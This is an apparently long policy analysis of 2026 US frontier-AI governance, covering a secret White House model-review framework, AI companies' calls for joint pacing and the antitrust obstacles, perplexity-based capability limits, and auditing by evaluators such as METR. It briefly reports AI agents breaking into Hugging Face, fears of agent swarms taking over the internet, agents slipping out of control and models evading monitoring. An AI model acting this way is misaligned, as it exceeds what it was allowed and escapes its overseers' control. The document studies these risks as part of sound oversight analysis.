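On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the deadline, and the next day White House staff reviewed the framework with companies. Accounts of who attended differ. Forlini's sources listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Two days later a source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful of companies were in the room. Both accounts may be right, since there was more than one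 meeting that day. In September Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, wrote that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

The public knows about the framework's contents only through unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to the fullest account, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only models that are closed-source (the developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risk. A mixture of officials, rather than a single office, will carry out each review. Several news outlets have reported much the same, but they may have relied on some of the same people.

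Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Reviewers therefore see something close to the finished product, but any delay comes when the company has already paid for most of the development and could otherwise start selling.

Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and that the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limit would seriously burden companies that use unreleased models in their research, but it would also address a danger that most pre-release rules miss. The limit might equally apply to government employees, because the order calls for confidentiality and insider-risk requirements to protect the models that companies hand over.

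The timing of a review matters because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were using an unreleased model, so a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the testing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

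### Did the companies set their own threshold?

The three leading developers saw the plans early and had a chance to change them. In May, before Trump signed the order, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which repeated a report in The Information. Reflection AI is a start-up that develops open-weight models, so the early consultation extended beyond the leaders.

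There is reasonably good evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the framework itself. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that they gave the administration feedback on a draft. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, reports secondhand that they submitted their edits jointly. A White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies, but did not deny that the three had seen the draft. The order had told officials to design the framework with developers.

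A stronger claim is that the companies designed the threshold that decides which models the government reviews. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear* says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had already cleared the system they were designing, but officials did not finish that system until a few days later. The article also wrongly calls the review mandatory. It relies on a TechTimes report from 28 July, and Enterprise DNA sells AI training and advice. The order leaves the benchmark and the threshold to government agencies. The companies may have given officials technical advice about the test, but this article is poor evidence that they did more.

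The three companies could have influenced the scope by another route, however. The order does not mention open-weight models. The requirement that a covered model be closed-source appears in the framework, which the three companies commented on, and all three sell closed models. Their interests can explain the exclusion of open models, since it reserves the government's attention for their own products. But their interests could have explained the opposite rule just as easily, because reviewing open models would have slowed their cheaper competitors. This is Roger Noll's problem again, that people who look for winners nearly always find some.

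Nvidia had a clearer interest in leaving open models out, because it sells chips to the companies that develop and run them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff attended the August meetings and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and the Commerce Secretary the week before. This shows that Nvidia had a motive and access, as the radio networks did in 1928, but not what Huang asked for. Comparing the drafts from before and after the companies commented would help show how much the companies changed. In early September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework and the legal authority behind it, though a final version alone would not show who wrote each clause.

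### Why smaller developers objected to a review that spared them

Leaving out open-weight models is odd on security grounds, because nobody can recall them after release, so a check beforehand matters more for them than for closed models. But there are also ordinary reasons for the exclusion. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that open models did not yet match the best American ones. Chinese developers would be unlikely to hand their models to the NSA, so reviewing open models might have slowed only the American ones. The NSA can also download and test an open model once it is released.

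The exemption saves open-weight developers from waiting for the government, and Nolan reports that some people expected it to help companies trying to catch up. But smaller and open-weight labs worried that customers would prefer models that looked "government-approved". Some did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, or what that would involve.

A rural hospital choosing software to find weaknesses in its network might feel this pressure. Suppose a service built on a closed model costs $200,000 a year, and one built on an open model works equally well and costs $80,000. If the hospital's insurer is more comfortable with a model the NSA has examined, the hospital may pay the extra $120,000 for the closed one. The smaller company then loses the customer or has to cut its price, though its own costs haven't risen, as rivals' costs do in Salop and Scheffman's model.

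The order could strengthen this preference. It directs the cybersecurity agency to make security tools easier to obtain, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models", and gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of who should benefit. An open-weight model can still be one of those tools, but under the reported definition it cannot be a covered model. The NSA's secrecy might weaken the effect, since companies may not be allowed to advertise the reviewers' findings. But the press reported OpenAI's clearance in July, before the launch. No one has published evidence that customers are switching for this reason, so the objection is still a prediction. It is most plausible for cautious buyers such as banks and hospitals.

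Smaller companies that do want to take part are also at a disadvantage. OpenAI has seen the framework and can plan a launch around it. Birch would not know the conditions until officials chose to tell it, and might already have promised customers a release date. Stan (2026) makes this argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Twenty-eight organisations made the same argument to Trump in a letter on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warning that a framework shared only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, which seldom agree about regulation.

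### The argument over secrecy and speed

The administration has given little public explanation for not publishing the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and an official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The policy behind the framework and the benchmarking is clearer. In the order, Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and promised to get the best and most secure technology into use quickly. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the aim as limiting security risks without losing the technological race to China.

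There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the government most feared. Speed is also a reasonable argument, since officials had a framework within 60 days and Congress has still not passed a law. But neither argument is a reason to hide how long reviews last or how officials choose trusted partners. The 28 organisations accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts.

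Supporters of stricter rules and opponents of regulation both criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants binding safety rules, compared AI companies to banks, whose outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks AI needs less regulation, predicted a system "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the rules were voluntary as well as secret. Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to put a civilian agency in charge, whose decisions people could question.

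The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Publication alone would not fix this. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE check the assessments, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners.

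Part of Norton's 1945 FM forecast rested on confidential military work, but he also testified in public, so other engineers could challenge the forecast at the time and anyone could later compare it with the measurements. If the NSA's benchmark overstates one model's hacking ability, a rival or an independent researcher has no comparable way to find out.

### The review in December 2026

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when the unknowns Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* included which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. No public version is known to have appeared by early December. The review therefore rests on the June order, on terms that only invited companies have seen, and on the possibility that Commerce will use export controls again. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would legally require approval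 before release.

Meanwhile, the White House has given the wider question of how to handle AI to a task force, the SI Force. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it used its first official meeting to ask the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and control of and accountability for the models themselves. The last two go beyond the hacking abilities that the June benchmark measures.

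The task force also plans to consult frontier developers. It has asked a council for advice, apparently the one that includes Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen. They could use the council to argue for the open-weight companies that were mostly left out of the August talks.

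## The AI companies' call for joint limits

The White House review can delay one company's model at a time. During 2026 the leading developers also began to ask for limits that would bind all of them at once, and for legal permission to agree on those limits. American law normally forbids competitors to agree to hold back, because customers then get less and cannot get a better product from a rival.

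### From one company to four

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026), the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead described a recent essay from Anthropic's institute on AI systems that might one day design their successors without human help. According to Felstead, Anthropic wrote in the essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, staff at AI companies published a joint statement on the subject.

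On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He said Anthropic would take the first step alone, but that some forms of coordination would need government support.

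Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening but said the details needed work. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that the midterm elections were 51 days away and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz thought a public promise of restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

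The White House followed on 29 September with a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." OpenAI, which had separately called for international standards, made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

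### Why the law stands in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. If every baker in a town agrees to bake less, the price of bread rises just as if they had fixed it. A pause in AI development is, in form, an agreement among competitors not to develop or sell new products.

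Felstead shows that the legal risk depends on how a pause is arranged. A company that pauses by its own choice runs little risk because it has agreed to nothing, but its competitors overtake it. Companies could instead sign separate contracts with a common auditor, who would test their models and order pauses. This is easier to defend, although one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's product. A formal pact is the riskiest. To work, it needs firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, which a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

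A safety defence may fail even if a court agrees to consider it. An association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and fall on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government approves.

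In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws against their competitors, the truckers. Four AI companies can therefore lobby Congress together for a limit, with much less legal risk than if they agreed on the limit among themselves.

### The exemption bill

One way around this is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would permit some agreements that antitrust law would otherwise forbid. Companies could share information, staff and equipment to deal with a listed danger, such as AI help with biological weapons, an AI system that escapes oversight, or theft of a model by a Chinese company. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, provided they first notified the Justice Department in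 writing of the danger and the planned restriction.

The bill would require the companies to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose. Suppose two companies hold back new models for six months because both models give dangerous advice about viruses. If their internal plans also include six more months of sales from the old models, a customer could argue that profit was a substantial reason for the delay.

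Other parts of the bill are looser. One clause says that the exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it applies only to the exchange of information and assistance, not to agreements that limit development. The bill also does not confine those agreements to the signatories' own models. Two cloud companies could therefore claim protection for refusing computing power to a start-up they considered dangerous, though they would still have to prove that safety was their only purpose.

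The Justice Department would receive a notice, which the public could not see, but would not have to approve the agreement. If the companies proved their purpose, the Attorney General could stop the agreement only by showing that it was likely to increase the AI dangers overall. Harm to competition would not be enough. The exemption has no expiry date. Supporters have also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill.

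### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September. They alleged an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, and asked for triple damages and a court order ending it. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and do not allege that the safety fears are fake.

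The plaintiffs argue from the sequence of events. Amodei wrote that certain conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

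The request is weak evidence, since a company trying to stay within the law would also make it. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence, but companies can work together on tests or security without agreeing to slow down. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because Musk endorsed an essay and Lehane did not name his company. The plaintiffs must also show that the alleged agreement harmed them, and at least one defendant had evidently kept improving its models. Anthropic's own charts include unreleased models from August, September and November, the last of them much stronger than any it had released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report.

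### A cartel or a race

Critics of the exemption think the companies want to escape ordinary law. The law professor Zephyr Teachout sees a cartel forming, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". A joint slowdown could raise the companies' profits. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mostly to avoid losing customers to one another. If all four halve their spending, each saves $5 billion and none loses a customer. Customers keep paying, but the models improve more slowly.

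The companies' competitive positions add to the suspicion. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that his strategy of raising safety standards by example works better for the leading company, though he said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

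Supporters reply that no company can leave the race unless its rivals do too. Felstead cites an earlier paper by Amanda Askell and others, which describes a problem where every developer would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by carrying on. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause for six months, and no developer did. The $10 billion example fits this account and the critics' equally well, because a company that sincerely feared its own product would also need its rivals to stop.

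David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call for joint limits was "just another bid for regulatory capture". This test is unfair to a company that believes the race argument, because under that argument slowing down alone achieves little. The test is fairer when applied to steps that a company can usefully take alone. Anthropic, for example, has let in outside evaluators without asking its competitors to go first.

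Teachout and the supporters agree that the companies want each other to be bound, but differ on who should bind them. Felstead thought the cleanest solution was a statute requiring developers to stop at set levels of capability, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with anyone. In June he considered this the least likely solution in the near term. By November Amodei was asking Congress for speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the draft SAFE AI Act of December would let officials impose them. Such a law would weaken the case for an exemption, although the companies could still influence the law.

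### Who would stay where they are

A limit on the rate of progress would keep the companies in their present order, as would the growth limits that the draft SAFE AI Act would allow. A ceiling on capability would let companies that are behind catch up, but it would also prevent a newcomer from overtaking the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic won their customers by offering better models. If the law held all models to the same level, a new company would lose its best way to enter the market. Customers would choose on price, habit and convenience, which would suit Google and Microsoft better than Anthropic or an unknown start-up.

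If a ceiling rises when developers meet a safety milestone, the effect on challengers depends on whether each company must meet it separately. If one company's solution counts for everyone and the company publishes it, challengers can use it for free. If each company must prove its own safeguards, the proof becomes a fixed cost, and the largest developers will probably pass first.

Companies outside the agreement would gain from it. Amodei accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because unrestrained Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. The same competition limits what a cartel could charge, since customers could turn to a Chinese model. Export controls would weaken that limit if they kept Chinese developers short of chips. Anthropic supports both the controls and the slowdown, citing security, but together they would leave American developers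 with less competition than either policy would alone.

### The dispute over perplexity

Any shared limit needs a shared measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for perplexity as that measure, which tracks how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026).

A model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose it gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens that came next. Their product is 1/16, and the square root of 16 is 4, so the model's perplexity over the two tokens is 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

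Pachocki expected new and transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not know which ones. He proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. One milestone might be a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures would help its competitors judge its progress.

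Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from a mass of text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems or writing code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Kaplan used OpenAI's own models as examples. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

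He also objects that companies could adjust their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. Kaplan considers that the more dangerous route, because Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to recent incidents.

OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in between came from training after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight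 frontier. If that held under a cap, developers would need about 23 months to make the progress they now make in a year. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to the leading closed models.

### How a measure can favour one firm

How a company divides text into tokens can determine which side of a limit it is on. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 221, but one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170. Their losses per token are 1.7 and 1.3, so a limit on loss per token set between those values would put the two companies on different sides.

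| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 130 | 170 |
| Total loss | 221 | 221 |
| Loss per token | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Loss per word | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Under a rule against going below 1.5 per token | may continue | must stop |

Company B, which resembles Anthropic in this example, must stop even though its model is no better. Measuring per word removes the difference. OpenAI staff immediately replied that this adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim still objected that a good-faith proposal should not leave the other side to explain why the rule needed correcting. The choice of test passage could also skew the comparison, since a model trained heavily on computer code will predict code well.

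Every alternative would also favour some companies. Limits on computing power favour those that need less of it. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A cap at that level would barely have affected those models, but it would have stopped a less efficient competitor. Kaplan suggested tracking loss together with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. The measures he added to loss are closer to the actual dangers, but they leave more room for argument about what to test and how to score it. A company whose strengths lie outside the test would have an advantage.

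This does not show that either company chose its measure to gain an advantage. OpenAI's proposal would not limit the kind of training that produced most of the company's progress from 2023 to 2025, so it had a possible motive. But OpenAI also revealed its own figures, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural measure for limits. Anthropic had reason to resist a measure that might have put it closer to the limit, but Kaplan's objections are still sound. Rules can favor established firms without a plot, as in 1928, when the radio commission chose stations for their equipment and finances and most of the best channels it assigned went to network affiliates.

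### Limits that would entrench less

A government that set the limits itself would remove most of the antitrust problem and could consult companies left out of the talks. It might still adopt the leading companies' preferred measures, so it would have to publish its tests and its reasons for choosing them. Felstead supports a narrow path for cooperation on safety but opposes any general antitrust exemption, and wants conditions that would stop companies from using cooperation as cover for collusion.

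The Schiff and Banks bill could meet more of that standard with a few changes. Congress could apply the ban on boycotts and market-sharing to agreements that limit development, confine those agreements to the signatories' own models, and require the notices to be published without their sensitive details. It could also require approval instead of notice. Approval would take longer, which matters if the danger is only months away. Officials might therefore let a short pause begin at once and review it afterwards.

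An expiry date would help because companies and officials get used to a restriction, as AM owners did to their clear channels. If an agreement lapsed after six months unless the companies produced new evidence of danger, challengers would at least know when they could argue against it. But Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out, in reply to Davidmanheim, that a limit on finished models lets companies go on improving their methods, so progress may jump when the limit expires. He would rather cap computing power or delay releases. A delay, like slow licensing, would be easier on a leader that already has a model on sale.

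## Who checks the AI companies

A licence, a limit on capability or a published safety plan only works if someone can find out what a company's models do and whether the company does what it promised. Most of the evidence is on the company's computers. People who examine an AI company see what it agrees to show them, interview the staff it makes available and may publish only what it allows. The officials Wagner studied received too much paper, but these examiners are more likely to miss the few documents that matter.

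### METR at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models help to build their successors could move on to a new generation before outsiders have examined the last one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, which is about half a year of one person's time. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

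METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. The published evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. Scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable calculations gave anything from 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9, which is nearly three years of progress in one at the earlier pace. METR chose a figure near two partly because of evidence that its readers cannot see.

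The terms allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the removed information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

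Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reason, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's reason is a good one for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down. But the same details are worth money, so a company that cared only about its lead would have redacted them too. Outsiders cannot check the missing evidence the way engineers could check Norton's forecast.

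AI companies are not always this secretive. METR reviewed four of them earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and reported that, apart from any exceptions noted in the text, they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. That review dealt with AI agents slipping out of control inside the companies, a subject that may have involved fewer trade secrets.

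METR's access also showed that Anthropic's public risk report of August left out uncertainty that the private version included. In the public report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was consistent with this, at just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

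Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Five days later, in its amended stock-market filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The timing does not show that METR's review prompted the statement.

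Before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a real check. Gyges pointed out that METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that METR acknowledges strong social ties between its employees and theirs. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

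METR's record is a partial answer to this. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey the company had relied on. But Gyges also objected that Anthropic can take back the authority it gives METR, and METR's good conduct does not change that. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic could refuse any of METR's requests, although it gave METR more than METR had expected.

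### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need company employees who can explain the records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

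A week later OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details. The researchers gave a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and the three said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

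Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality policy while doing legitimate work with an evaluator. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the three shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. The researchers feared that the episode had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whoever was right, it could also make METR's work harder, because employees who are unsure what they may share have good reason to say less in the next interview or to ask a company lawyer first.

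### The federal testers

The government has its own testers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It could suggest improvements but had no power to stop a launch. That year the institute and its British counterpart published results for one model from each company, in both cases after its release. Testers with access to a model can measure its skill at hacking or biology, but they cannot learn from that access how the company trained the model, what went wrong during training or how staff use versions the public never sees.

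The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. That year it published an unfavourable evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it could test without the company's agreement because their weights are public. The leading American models are closed, so CAISI needs the companies' consent to test them before release.

The administration has since renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and brought it closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated a story in The Information that three of the office's senior officials would report to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. By November the centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research,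 according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Closer contact might help officials coordinate the centre's tests with the NSA's classified benchmark. But the White House wants American companies to release new models quickly, and it has been in conflict with Anthropic. An unfavourable test result could embarrass the administration or, if the model were Anthropic's, be useful to it. No one has shown that officials changed or suppressed a result, but if the centre published nothing, outsiders would find it hard to tell.

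### Auditors by 31 December

On 3 December the White House's SI Force and the six companies that had signed its September accord (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed on dates for their promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form an internal team to monitor model safety; hire an external auditor; announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
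| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty for a missed date (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). It also sets no date for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on 30 December for an audit that begins in June and still keep its promise.

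The deadline requires little new work from Anthropic, which said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was already working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Other signatories may have to start from nothing, but the accord has no penalties, so it can hardly raise their costs. The accord could matter more as a model for later rules. If Congress requires audits in 2027, the contracts that six companies signed in a hurry will be the obvious examples to copy.

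California's AI law, SB 53, left out the yearly audit that the vetoed SB 1047 would have required. The largest developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how involved outside evaluators were, but they do not have to use any.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Suppose an audit firm has four clients that each pay it $5 million a year. If one leaves after a harsh report, the firm loses a quarter of its income, and the other three clients will know why that one left. The firm can keep its clients without lying, by giving them the benefit of the doubt or agreeing to examine only what they ask it to.

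Economists have tested a remedy for this conflict of interest on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013, some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show which mattered most. Measuring pollution is also much easier than judging whether an AI model might deceive its developer.

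Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but in December 2025 the two announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's models. A consultancy that earns money by selling a client's product has some reason not to find the product dangerous. Auditors have had a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed the following year, Congress restricted what auditors could sell to the companies they audited and set up a board to oversee them.

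Accreditation could also favour large developers by giving them a say in who may audit their competitors. A regulator would sensibly want auditors who have examined frontier models before. METR has that experience because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with it. A new evaluator cannot gain the same experience unless a developer gives it access to such models.

A shortage of qualified auditors would hurt smaller developers most. Consultancies with thousands of staff could do many audits at once, but the few specialist groups could not. Birch, the imaginary start-up with annual revenue of about $18 million, might have to pay $2 million for an audit, or 11% of its revenue. The same fee would be about 0.003% of Anthropic's revenue. Birch's investors could cover the fee more easily than they could make up for a delay. July's FRONTIER Act set a 90-day deadline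 for newly large companies, so Birch might have had to find an auditor while the specialists were busy with OpenAI and Google.

A compulsory levy could reduce both problems. If every developer paid 0.05% of its revenue into a fund, Birch would pay about $9,000 a year and Anthropic about $34 million. A regulator could use the fund to assign auditors, so no company could dismiss an auditor or reward a lenient one. The largest contributors would still have a reason to lobby over the fund's budget and rules.

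### Ways to depend less on the companies

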